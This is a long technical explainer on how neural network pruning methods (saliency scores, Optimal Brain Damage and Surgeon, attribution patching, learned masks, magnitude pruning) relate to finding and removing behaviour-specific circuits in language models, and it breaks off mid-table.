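# What Network Pruning Research Shows About Finding and Removing Behaviour-Specific Circuits

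## Pruning, circuits and the operation they share

Neural network pruning removes parts of a network, usually to make it smaller, faster or cheaper to run. Circuit discovery looks for the parts of a network that carry out one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's inner workings produce its outputs. Engineers have pruned networks since the late 1980s, while circuit discovery dates from about 2020. Their aims differ, but both involve switching off some of the network and measuring what changes. Pruning experiments are therefore relevant to whether researchers can find the parts of a model responsible for a single behaviour and remove them without badly damaging the rest.

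### The parts of a network

The smallest parts of a network are its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from earlier ones. In networks for images, a small block of weights called a filter slides across the picture, and the grid of activations it produces is called a channel.

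Most current language models are transformers, and circuit researchers mostly describe them in the terms of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's. An MLP layer consists of ordinary neurons. Heads and MLP layers never overwrite the vector at a position; they add to it. The running total is the residual stream:

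stream after a block = stream before it + outputs of the block's heads + output of its MLP layer

Since the residual stream is a sum, the input to a late head splits into terms, one from the original token and one from each earlier head and MLP layer. An edge is the connection that carries one of these terms to one later component. Deleting a head removes its output everywhere, while deleting an edge removes that output from the input of only one later component.

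Neurons often don't correspond to single concepts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also followed a clean car detector into the next layer, where the car signal was spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition, meaning that the network represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reproduced the effect in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 90% sparsity, with each feature usually absent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because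 activating one looks like slightly activating its neighbours. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition, in which features are in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each of them to a stated tolerance. Because features share neurons, pruning one neuron can damage several unrelated behaviours.

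Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, to rebuild a layer's activations using only a few directions at a time from a large learned dictionary. They hope each direction stands for one feature. Shi and colleagues caution that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Two histories

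*The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network* (2017) traces pruning to 1989, when Mozer and Smolensky proposed removing whole units. Optimal Brain Damage, by LeCun and colleagues, appeared the same year and scored individual weights by how much the network's error would rise without them. Its successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, refined the estimate, and pruning individual weights became the norm. The procedure has changed little since. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes it as training, pruning, retraining, and repeating if desired. The early scores took a lot of computation for networks with millions of weights, so in 2015 Han and colleagues deleted the smallest weights instead and retrained. According to *Efficient and Robust Machine Learning for Real-World Systems* (2018), this shrank the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG-16 by factors of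 9 and 13. Later researchers, whose work *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) surveys, removed whole filters and investigated whether small subnetworks could train well alone (the lottery ticket hypothesis). *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) continues the "Optimal Brain" line, and pruning is now applied to large language models too.

Circuit discovery began with vision models. Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights between them, and in InceptionV1 they could sometimes see the algorithm in the weights. For example, a curve detector had strong positive connections to simpler curve detectors, arranged in the shape of the curve. The 2021 framework extended this work to transformers, but only to toy ones with at most two layers and no MLPs. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) then traced a natural behaviour through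 GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Their circuits were coarser, made of whole heads instead of features. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search with ACDC, an algorithm that works back from the output and deletes every edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. One of their test prompts was "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which should be completed with a number above 17. For that behaviour, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already identified.

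### A mask and a measurement

Conmy and colleagues also used two existing methods as circuit finders, one that ranks attention heads for pruning and one that learns which components to keep. They needed few changes to do this. They changed the measure to agreement with the full model's predictions on one task, and they changed what replaces a removed part. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) also connects circuit finding to pruning, tracing the scores of current circuit methods back to Mozer and Smolensky.

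The common operation is a mask *m*, with one entry for each part of the network. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, write it as:

value passed on = *m* × original value + (1 − *m*) × replacement value

The part works as before when *m* is 1, and the replacement is used instead when *m* is 0. Values in between occur only during the search, so that the mask can be trained by gradual adjustment, as weights are. The goal is to find the smallest subnetwork whose loss on a task stays within a tolerance ε of the full model's loss. This is compression if the task is everything the network learned to do and the replacement is zero.

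The choice of replacement matters. One example is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary".

**Zero ablation** sets a part's output to 0. It is simple, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zero is usually outside the range of values the rest of the network received in training. Later parts may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

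**Mean ablation** replaces the part's activation with its average over a set of texts. This erases whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so what the experiment removes depends on the set. Averaging over sentences like the one above would preserve the fact that a name occurs twice, which is the clue the model needs. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

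**Ablation with a contrasting input** replaces a component's value with the one it takes on a similar prompt that has a different answer, such as a prompt with different names. The model really produces these values, but the test covers only what differs between the two prompts. It misses a component that matters because the answer must be a name, since that component has much the same value in both runs. Haider and colleagues prefer this option because a mask search that inserts zeros or means might assemble a new solution from the leftover components instead of uncovering the one the model uses.

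| | Compression pruning | Circuit discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep everything the network does, at lower cost | Isolate the parts behind one behaviour |
| Data | Training data, or a general sample | Prompts for one task, usually with contrasting prompts |
| Unit removed | Weights, neurons, channels, heads, layers | Edges, heads, MLP layers, neurons, autoencoder features |
| Replacement value | Zero | Mean, or value on a contrasting input; sometimes zero |
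| Retraining | Usual, often in several rounds | None; the weights stay fixed |
| Success | Overall accuracy for a given size or speed | Match to the full model on the task, with few parts |

The retraining row matters because retraining changes how a result should be interpreted. If a pruned network does well after retraining, its surviving weights were able to learn the task, but they may or may not have been performing it before retraining.

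### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

A researcher who calls some parts of a network "the circuit" for a behaviour could mean that they are sufficient, necessary or specific. The parts are sufficient if they reproduce the behaviour when everything else is ablated. They are necessary if ablating them alone makes the behaviour fail. They are specific if ablating them harms the target behaviour and little else.

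A toy network with four neurons, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, shows how much these differ. Each neuron has activation 1, or 0 if ablated. The target behaviour has the score *t* = *ab* + *cd*, so there are two routes to it, each requiring both of its neurons. A second behaviour has the score *u* = 2*bc*. Either behaviour succeeds when its score is at least 1. In the intact network, both scores are 2.

| Neurons named | *t* with only these kept | *t* with these ablated | *u* with these ablated | What holds |
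|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | 1 | 1 | 0 | Sufficiency only |
| *a*, *c* | 0 | 0 | 0 | Necessity only |
| *a* | 0 | 1 | 2 | Specificity only |
| *a*, *d* | 0 | 0 | 2 | Necessity and specificity |

Ablating *a* alone halves the target behaviour's score and doesn't affect the second behaviour, so *a* is specific, but ablating it doesn't remove the target behaviour. No set of these four neurons has all three properties, because a sufficient set must contain a complete route, and every route includes a neuron that the second behaviour depends on.

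Now suppose someone wants to delete the target behaviour. A search for the smallest subnetwork that still performs it will return either *a* and *b* or *c* and *d*. Deleting either pair leaves the target working and destroys the other behaviour. The right pair to delete is *a* and *d*, but no search for a sufficient subnetwork would return that pair, because it cannot perform the target on its own.

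The toy example combines the AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use in *How to use and interpret activation patching* to explain why sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) formalises this as a theorem. In its model, whether inserting a part's value can flip the output depends on how much that value differs between two inputs, whereas the damage from ablating the part depends on its contribution to one of them. Without further assumptions, neither quantity bounds the other. Redundancy is the standard way for a part to be sufficient without being necessary, since several parts may each be able to flip the output alone.

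Specificity fails in real models too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For most tasks, ablating the circuit hurt accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size and composition, so the circuits passed a test of necessity. The paper then compared the drop from ablating a task's own circuit with the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits. For circuits made of heads and whole MLP layers, the difference was 0.7 percentage points under one scoring method and 5.4 under another. For circuits made of single neurons, it rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points. Much of each coarser circuit was needed for every task. Ablating the neuron circuit for the Mary-and-John task, however, left accuracy on that task unchanged.

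### The recurring example: indirect object identification

That task, indirect object identification, is the most studied behaviour in circuit research. The prompt mentions two people, repeats one of them as the giver, and stops where the recipient's name belongs. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the gap between the raw scores the model assigns to the two names. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the recipient's name the higher score 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

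They reported a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. Three classes perform the main steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Name mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. The other classes support these steps, make the correct answer less likely, or take over when the name movers are missing.

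When the researchers mean-ablated every other head, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, which is good evidence of sufficiency. However, they left all the MLP layers in place, and the model cannot do the task without the ones after the first layer. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether the two would degrade alike. The circuit and the model did degrade alike for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original effect. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The researchers did not include specificity in their criteria for evaluating the circuit.

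Researchers still use the task to test new methods, and the original circuit is no longer the only candidate. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two subnetworks of GPT-2, each with about 4% of the edges, that choose the right name every time when all other edges are set to zero. Of the edges used by either subnetwork, 4.1% appear in both. Anyone who wants to remove the behaviour by deleting its circuit would therefore have to specify which circuit they mean.

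Compression researchers have long dealt with rival subnetworks, misleading scores and dispensable parts. But they were trying to preserve all of a network's behaviour at once, and they could usually retrain the network afterwards. Which of their lessons apply to a single behaviour, and which depend on those two conditions?

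## What an importance score estimates

Before they remove anything, researchers in both fields usually give each part of the network an importance score, a number for how much the loss (or some other measure) would change without that part. They could get the exact number by removing each part in turn and running the network. But GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and each would need its own run on every prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore estimate most practical scores from derivatives, without removing anything. Nearly all these estimates come from one formula and differ mainly in which of its terms they leave out.

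### The formula behind the scores

Suppose each weight *wᵢ* changes by a small amount *δᵢ*. The Taylor expansion approximates the resulting change in the loss *L* from slopes and curvatures at the current weights:

change in *L* ≈ Σ *gᵢδᵢ* + ½ Σ *hᵢᵢδᵢ²* + ½ Σ *hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ* (the last sum over *i* ≠ *j*)

Here *gᵢ* is the gradient, the slope of the loss along weight *i*, and *hᵢᵢ* is the curvature, the rate at which that slope changes. The cross terms *hᵢⱼ* describe how changing one weight alters the slope along another. All the *h* values together form a matrix, the Hessian. Removing a weight means setting *δ* = −*w*, so for one weight alone:

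cost of removing *w* ≈ −*g·w* + ½·*h·w²*

The expansion is reliable for small changes, but deleting a part is often a large change, which causes many of the failures described below.

### Slopes: skeletonization

In 1989 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. To estimate this, they imagined a gate *α* on the unit's output *x*, equal to 1 in the intact network and 0 once the unit is gone. They measured the slope of the error at *α* = 1 and assumed that it stayed the same all the way down to 0:

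relevance ≈ −∂*L*/∂*α* = −*x* · ∂*L*/∂*x*

The second form follows from the chain rule, because the rest of the network receives *αx*. It is the slope term of the expansion, applied to an activation instead of a weight. One backward pass, which training already uses to compute gradients, gives the score of every unit.

One test of the relevance estimate used a network with four inputs, only one of which it needed. The trained weights on the inputs were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, roughly in line with how well each input correlated with the answer, so the weights alone made two unneeded inputs look useful. The relevance estimates were 0.46, −0.03, 0.01 and −0.02. The true relevance of the needed input was 5.36, so its estimate was more than ten times too small, but the estimates still ranked that input first, which is enough for deciding what to delete next.

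The choice of error measure mattered more. In another test, one hidden unit handled a rule that covered 15 of 16 input patterns, and a second unit handled the one exception. With the usual squared error, the rule unit scored 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033, when the rule unit should have scored higher. The slope of a squared error shrinks to zero as the output approaches its target, and the network had learned the 15 ordinary patterns best. Mozer and Smolensky switched to the absolute error, whose slope does not shrink, and the rule unit then scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17.

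### Curvatures: Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, dealt with the vanishing slope by dropping it. If training has converged, the loss is at a minimum, every *g* is zero, and the term −*g·w* disappears. They also ignored the cross terms and everything beyond second order. What remains is a score they called saliency:

saliency = ½·*h·w²*

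An earlier, simple strategy was to delete the smallest weights. If weight A has *w* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, and weight B has *w* = 0.5 and *h* = 10, then A's saliency is ½ × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 and B's is ½ × 10 × 0.25 = 1.25. By this estimate, deleting the smaller weight, B, would raise the loss about six times as much as deleting A. In a digit-recognition network with 2,578 free parameters, Le Cun and colleagues found that deleting by saliency raised the loss much less than deleting by size.

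Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, put the cross terms back. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, removes weight *q* and adjusts all the other weights at the same time to limit the damage. The problem is to minimise ½·*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*, the second-order cost, subject to *δq* = −*wq*. A Lagrange multiplier *λ* for the constraint gives *Hδ* = −*λeq*, where *eq* is a vector with a 1 in position *q* and zeros elsewhere. Solving for *δ* and choosing *λ* to satisfy the constraint gives the adjustment and its cost:

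*δ* = −(*wq* / [*H*⁻¹]*qq*) · *H*⁻¹*eq*

cost = *wq²* / (2[*H*⁻¹]*qq*)

If the Hessian has no cross terms, [*H*⁻¹]*qq* is 1/*hqq* and the estimated increase in loss reduces to Optimal Brain Damage's saliency. If the curvature is also the same for every weight, the ranking is by *w²*. So anyone who prunes by magnitude is in effect assuming that the loss curves equally in all directions. Hassibi and Stork found large cross terms in every problem they tried. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each removed a different weight from a nine-weight network trained to compute exclusive-or. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still do the task, and retraining did not restore the other two networks' performance.

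For two weights that both equal 1, each with curvature 1 and a cross term of 0.9, Optimal Brain Damage estimates that removing either one increases the loss by 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon removes one and corrects for it by raising the other to 1.9, which brings the estimated increase down to 0.095. SparseGPT and Wanda, two later pruners for large language models, use scores related to Optimal Brain Surgeon's.

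This difference matters when researchers use the score to find circuits. Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates how much the error increases when a weight is removed and the other weights are adjusted to compensate. In circuit discovery the weights stay fixed, so a researcher who wants to know whether a part is necessary needs the increase without adjustment (0.5), not the increase after it (0.095).

### The slope returns

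An untrained network is not at a minimum of its loss, so its slopes are informative. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, used them to prune before training. They put a gate *c* on every weight, as Mozer and Smolensky had done for units, and scored each weight by how steeply the loss changes as the gate starts to close:

score = |∂*L*/∂*c*| = |*w* · ∂*L*/∂*w*|

*SNIP* objects to magnitude and Hessian scores because both depend on the scale of the weights, which varies with design choices such as the type of normalisation layer. Its own score needs one batch of examples and no retraining between scoring and pruning, so *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) adopted it to extract circuits from image networks.

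Slopes are also useful in trained networks if one takes absolute values before averaging over examples. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) scored each channel by the average of |*x* · ∂*L*/∂*x*| across examples. At a minimum of the loss, *x* · ∂*L*/∂*x* itself averages to about zero over the training data, even for an active channel, because examples that would benefit from a stronger channel cancel out those that would benefit from a weaker one. If the values follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the average of their absolute values is *σ*√(2/π), or about 0.8*σ*. A channel thus scores highly when its contribution varies a lot from example to example. With their code, computing Optimal Brain Damage scores took 30 times as long as computing these scores.

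Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the same formula to attention heads. They gave each head a mask variable *ξ* and scored the head by averaging |∂*L*/∂*ξ*| over examples. By the chain rule, |∂*L*/∂*ξ*| equals |Att · ∂*L*/∂Att|, where Att is the head's output vector and · is the dot product. They note that this score is equivalent to that of Molchanov and colleagues.

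### Attribution patching

Circuit researchers use the same slope with a different replacement value. Let *x* be a component's activation on the original prompt, *x′* its activation on a contrasting prompt, and *M* the measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Replacing *x* with *x′* changes *M* by approximately:

(*x′* − *x*) · ∂*M*/∂*x*

This is attribution patching. If *x′* = 0, it becomes −*x* · ∂*M*/∂*x*, which is Mozer and Smolensky's relevance estimate with *M* in place of the error. Molchanov et al. and Michel et al. average the same quantity, up to sign. Kramár et al. credit the approximation partly to the pruning literature.

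*Attribution Patching* (Nanda) described the method in the opposite direction, starting from the contrasting prompt and inserting activations from the original. Either way, scoring every component takes two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) and one backward pass. Nanda estimated that this makes testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL about 30,000 times faster. The approximation was decent for small pieces such as single head outputs, but bad for the whole residual stream, where the replacement is a much larger change. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) extended the method to edges. An edge's score is the change in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiver's input, which works because that input is a sum of separate outputs.

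Le Cun and colleagues had good reason to drop the slope, which was zero because training had minimised the loss they were measuring. It is safe to use here because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small to predict text in general, not to maximise the gap between two names on a few hundred prompts. Strengthening or weakening a name mover head a little still changes that gap, so the slope is not zero, and its sign shows whether strengthening the head increases or decreases the gap.

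One exception is the KL divergence, which some circuit researchers use to measure how far the altered model's predicted probability distribution is from the intact model's. Before any alteration, the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its slope is zero too. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) note in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that plain attribution patching therefore cannot use this measure. The slope is also zero in Optimal Brain Damage, but there the cause is training rather than the choice of measure.

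Attribution patching, like any ablation with a contrasting input, also misses components that behave the same on both prompts, because *x′* − *x* is zero for them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, cite earlier findings that different contrasts for one task can produce systematically different circuits. Their method uses no contrasting prompt. They average weight gradients over paraphrases of each prompt, find the few main directions in those averages, and score each head or MLP matrix by its share in them. This avoids the arbitrary choice of a contrast, but someone has to decide what counts as a paraphrase, which is also arbitrary.

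### Flat responses and integrated gradients

Suppose a measure is *y* = min(1, *x*), where *x* is a component's value, which is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. Replacing the original value with the contrasting one lowers *y* from 1 to 0. But the slope at *x* = 2 is 0, so the score is also 0.

Integrated gradients, which researchers first used to find which inputs matter to a prediction, replaces the slope at the starting point with the average slope along the path. From *x* = 2 to 1 the slope is 0, and from 1 to 0 it is 1, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the change in *x*, −2, gives −1, the true effect. This always works for a single number, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change.

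Hanna and colleagues built this into edge attribution patching. They run the model on a series of blends between the two prompts and average the gradients:

score = (*x′* − *x*) · (1/*m*) Σ ∂*L*/∂*v*, at inputs *z′* + (*k*/*m*)(*z* − *z′*) for *k* = 1, …, *m*

Here *v* is the input to the edge's receiver, and *z* and *z′* are the token vectors of the two prompts. The blends don't correspond to any actual text, since nothing lies halfway between two names, but the model can still process the vectors. Five steps were enough in practice. The method also makes KL divergence usable, because its slope is no longer zero once the input has moved away from the original prompt.

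Later work has mostly adjusted the path. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes gradients at the middle of each step instead of the end, so with *m* steps the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*m²* instead of 1/*m*, without extra computation. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path with one that it adjusts at each step using gradients, so that less of the path lies in flat regions. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, distinguishes blending the prompts, which needs one series of runs, from blending the activations, which needs a separate series for each layer.

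Kramár and colleagues take a more targeted approach, addressing two sources of error. The first is a flat region common in attention. A head converts its raw scores for the tokens into attention weights that sum to 1, and when nearly all the weight is already on one token, small changes to the raw scores barely matter, although large ones would. They therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and use the slope only for the rest of the model. The second arises when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers, so a small error in either estimate can make the total look negligible. To correct for this, they recompute the scores once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values.

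Underestimates of this kind are more harmful than overestimates. The usual advice is to check the top-ranked components by replacing their activations, which exposes any that scored too high but misses any that scored too low to be checked.

### What an absolute value hides

Most of these scores are absolute values. In an example with three heads and two prompts, removing head P lowers the logit difference by 1 on both prompts. Removing Q raises it by 1 on both. Removing R lowers it by 1 on one prompt and raises it by 1 on the other. The average absolute effect is 1 for all three heads, while the signed averages are −1 for P, +1 for Q and 0 for R.

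Ignoring the sign makes sense for compression, because all three heads affect the output and a signed average would make R look idle. Michel and colleagues call the absolute value crucial for this reason, and Molchanov and colleagues got better accuracy with it. Circuit researchers often want the absolute value too. Hanna and colleagues select edges by absolute score because signed selection would leave out the parts that work against the right answer. A circuit chosen by signed scores would perform better but describe the model less well.

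Someone trying to remove a behaviour needs the opposite, because deleting Q would strengthen the behaviour. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, therefore keep the score's sign when choosing which weights to delete.

### Parts that depend on each other

All the corrections so far bring a score closer to the true effect of removing one part, but even the true effect can be misleading. The table shows the drop in *y* under three measures for two parts, *a* and *b*, which each equal 1 in the intact network and 0 when removed.

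| | *y* = min(1, *a* + *b*) | *y* = *a·b* | *y* = *a* + *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost of removing *a* alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| True cost of removing *b* alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| True cost of removing both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Slope score of each part | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated-gradients score of each part, both fading together | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Suppose a behaviour's strength depends on two parts, *a* and *b*, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when removed. If the strength is min(1, *a* + *b*), each part is a backup for the other. Removing either one alone has no effect, just as with a part that does nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. If the strength is *a·b*, each part is useless without the other. Removing either one lowers the strength by 1, as it would if they contributed independently, but removing both also lowers it by 1 rather than 2. Single-part removal scores, however exact,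 therefore can't distinguish a backup from a useless part, or joint dependence from independent contributions.

Integrated gradients gives both parts of the backup pair nonzero scores if they fall to 0 together as the prompt changes, and the scores add up to the effect of removing both. But the mutually dependent pair also gets ½ and ½, even though removing one part eliminates the output there and has no effect in the backup pair. If *a* falls to 0 while *b* stays at 1, min(1, *a* + *b*) stays at 1 and *a* scores 0 again.

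The Taylor expansion accounts for only one of these cases. For *a·b*, the two slope terms alone predict a drop of 2, and adding the cross term corrects this to the exact value, 1. The function min(1, *a* + *b*) is flat around the starting point, so every derivative there is zero and adding more terms would not help.

Interactions also occur in real networks. In the digit network of Le Cun and colleagues, the sum of the saliencies predicted the loss well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that, the real loss rose above the prediction, partly because of the neglected cross terms. Michel and colleagues found that pruning heads in order of the measured effect of removing each one alone gave worse results than pruning them in order of the gradient score.

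One could measure pairs directly, but GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and pairs are not enough if three parts back each other up. Chen and colleagues instead sample pairs of features from a model that substitutes for the original's MLP layers. They define the synergy of a pair as how much of the behaviour the two features restore together, minus what each restores alone. For *a·b* this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. They compute synergy only for features close to the cut-off, pairing each with eight features safely above it, and move those with high synergy up the ranking. On indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, this reduced the KL divergence from the original model from 1.33 to 1.22 with 50 features, but made no difference with 200. They ignore negative synergy, which is the sign of a backup, so the method finds features that work together but misses those that can replace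 each other.

### Re-scoring and learned masks

The older way to handle interactions is to remove a little, recompute the scores and repeat. Mozer and Smolensky removed one unit at a time, and Molchanov and colleagues one channel at a time. With min(1, *a* + *b*), removing *a* doesn't change the output, but removing *b* afterwards would lower it by 1, so *b* stays. With *a·b*, both parts stay unless one is forced out, after which removing the other has no effect and it can go too. ACDC, the automated circuit search from the previous section, also works step by step, using measured effects. The drawback is that early choices are final, and which of two backups survives depends only on which one the procedure tests first.

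A learned mask lets all the parts compete at once. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, keep the model's weights fixed and train one mask value per edge to solve:

minimise the KL divergence between the full model's and the masked model's predictions, with at least a fraction *c* of the edges removed

Mask values between 0 and 1 can leave the search without a definite choice between parts. Suppose it minimises 1 − *y* plus 0.1 for each unit of mask, where *y* = min(1, *mₐ* + *m_b*) and *mₐ* and *m_b* are the mask values of parts *a* and *b*. Keeping *a* alone and keeping half of each part both give a loss of 0.1. The half-and-half mask is not a subnetwork, and rounding it could keep both parts or neither. Random gates remove the tie. If each gate opens fully and independently with probability *pₐ* or *p_b* and is otherwise shut, the expected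 loss is (1 − *pₐ*)(1 − *p_b*) + 0.1(*pₐ* + *p_b*). This is 0.35 when both probabilities are ½ and 0.1 when one part is always kept and the other never is, so training moves towards keeping just one part.

The hard concrete distribution is a version of such gates that gradient descent can train. For each edge the search learns a number *θ*, draws a random *u* between 0 and 1, and computes:

*s* = sigmoid((log *u* − log(1 − *u*) + *θ*) / *β*)

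*m* = min(1, max(0, 1.2*s* − 0.1))

The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *β* controls how sharply. Stretching *s* slightly beyond that range and clipping it makes values of exactly 0 and 1 common, while values in between still pass a gradient back to *θ*. Bhaskar and colleagues add a penalty for missing the target sparsity, raise the target gradually during training, and finally round each mask value at a threshold such as 0.5. High sparsity was hard to reach with edge masks alone, so they also gave each component a mask that can shut off all its outgoing edges at once.

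Straight-through gradients are another way to handle the rounding problem. The forward pass rounds every mask value to 0 or 1, so the model always runs as a real subnetwork. The true slope of the rounding is zero almost everywhere, which provides no signal for training the mask, so the backward pass treats the slope as 1. The resulting gradient is inexact but often works well enough for training.

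A successful mask search keeps both parts of *a·b* and one part of min(1, *a* + *b*). Its random draws determine which of the two backups it keeps, and the finished mask does not show that the other exists. Deleting the parts the search returns would then leave the behaviour working, as in the earlier four-neuron example.

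## Compression experiments: when weight size stopped predicting importance

For about a decade, researchers usually pruned networks by deleting the smallest weights, ignoring slopes and curvatures. This method, magnitude pruning, needs no data. It performed well compared with much more elaborate methods until researchers tried it on large language models, where it often made the model unusable. The failure showed that a weight's importance depends on the inputs it receives, and so on the text researchers use to measure it.

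### How magnitude pruning became the standard

Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, shrank AlexNet and VGG-16 by magnitude pruning and retraining, with no loss of accuracy.

Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether more sophisticated methods beat magnitude pruning. They ran over 4,000 experiments on two large networks, the image classifier ResNet-50 and a transformer that translates English into German. One method, variational dropout, learns how much random noise each weight can tolerate and removes the weights that tolerate the most. Another, *l*₀ regularisation, trains the hard concrete gates that circuit researchers later used for edge masks. Both had done very well on small datasets. On the translation task, magnitude pruning was the best method at high sparsity.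 On ResNet-50, hundreds of attempts with *l*₀ regularisation either removed nothing or reduced the classifier to near-random guessing. Magnitude pruning removed 80% of ResNet-50's weights and left its accuracy at 76.52%, compared with 76.69% for the intact network. For this result, Gale and colleagues left the first layer unpruned, removed no more than 80% of the last layer's weights, and trained for 1.5 times as long.

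Gale and colleagues also deleted weights at random, and the translation models still worked surprisingly well. They suggest that the models recovered as training continued. Good accuracy after pruning and training is therefore weak evidence that the deleted weights were unimportant.

### Layer collapse

Gale and colleagues mostly removed the same fraction of weights from every layer. The alternative is to rank all the network's weights together and delete the lowest-ranked ones. This lets important layers keep more weights, but it can also empty a layer completely, which blocks the signal and prevents the network from learning. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, explained why this failure, called layer collapse, happens in networks pruned before training.

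Their explanation covers scores of the form weight × slope, such as those in *Skeletonization*. The common activation function ReLU passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling every weight into a ReLU neuron (and its bias) and halving every weight out of it therefore leaves the network's output the same. This means the incoming and outgoing weights must have equal total scores. In a simple network without biases, the total is then the same for every layer, so weights in large layers have low scores on average.

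Suppose layer A has 100 weights, layer B has 10,000, and each layer's scores add up to 1, divided evenly among its weights. Each weight in A then scores 0.01, and each weight in B scores 0.0001. Keeping the 100 highest-scoring weights would keep all of A and none of B. Pruning in rounds and recomputing the scores after each one avoids this. Once B has lost half its weights, the remaining ones share the same total and score 0.0002 each, and their scores keep rising as B shrinks until they match A's. Tanaka and colleagues proved that recomputing positive scores of this kind between rounds prevents layer collapse, and they used this result to build SynFlow, a pruning method that uses no data.

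Circuit searches that rank parts from all layers together may have a similar bias, because attribution scores also multiply a value by a gradient. The theorem does not hold exactly in transformers, which use other nonlinear functions, but a low score in a very large layer could still partly reflect the layer's size.

### Large activations in language models

Retraining a model with billions of weights is expensive, so researchers wanted to prune language models in one step, without retraining them. Frantar and Alistarh (2023) tried this on the OPT family of models in *SparseGPT*. They measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The table gives their results on Wikipedia text at 50% sparsity.

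| OPT model size | Intact | Magnitude | SparseGPT |
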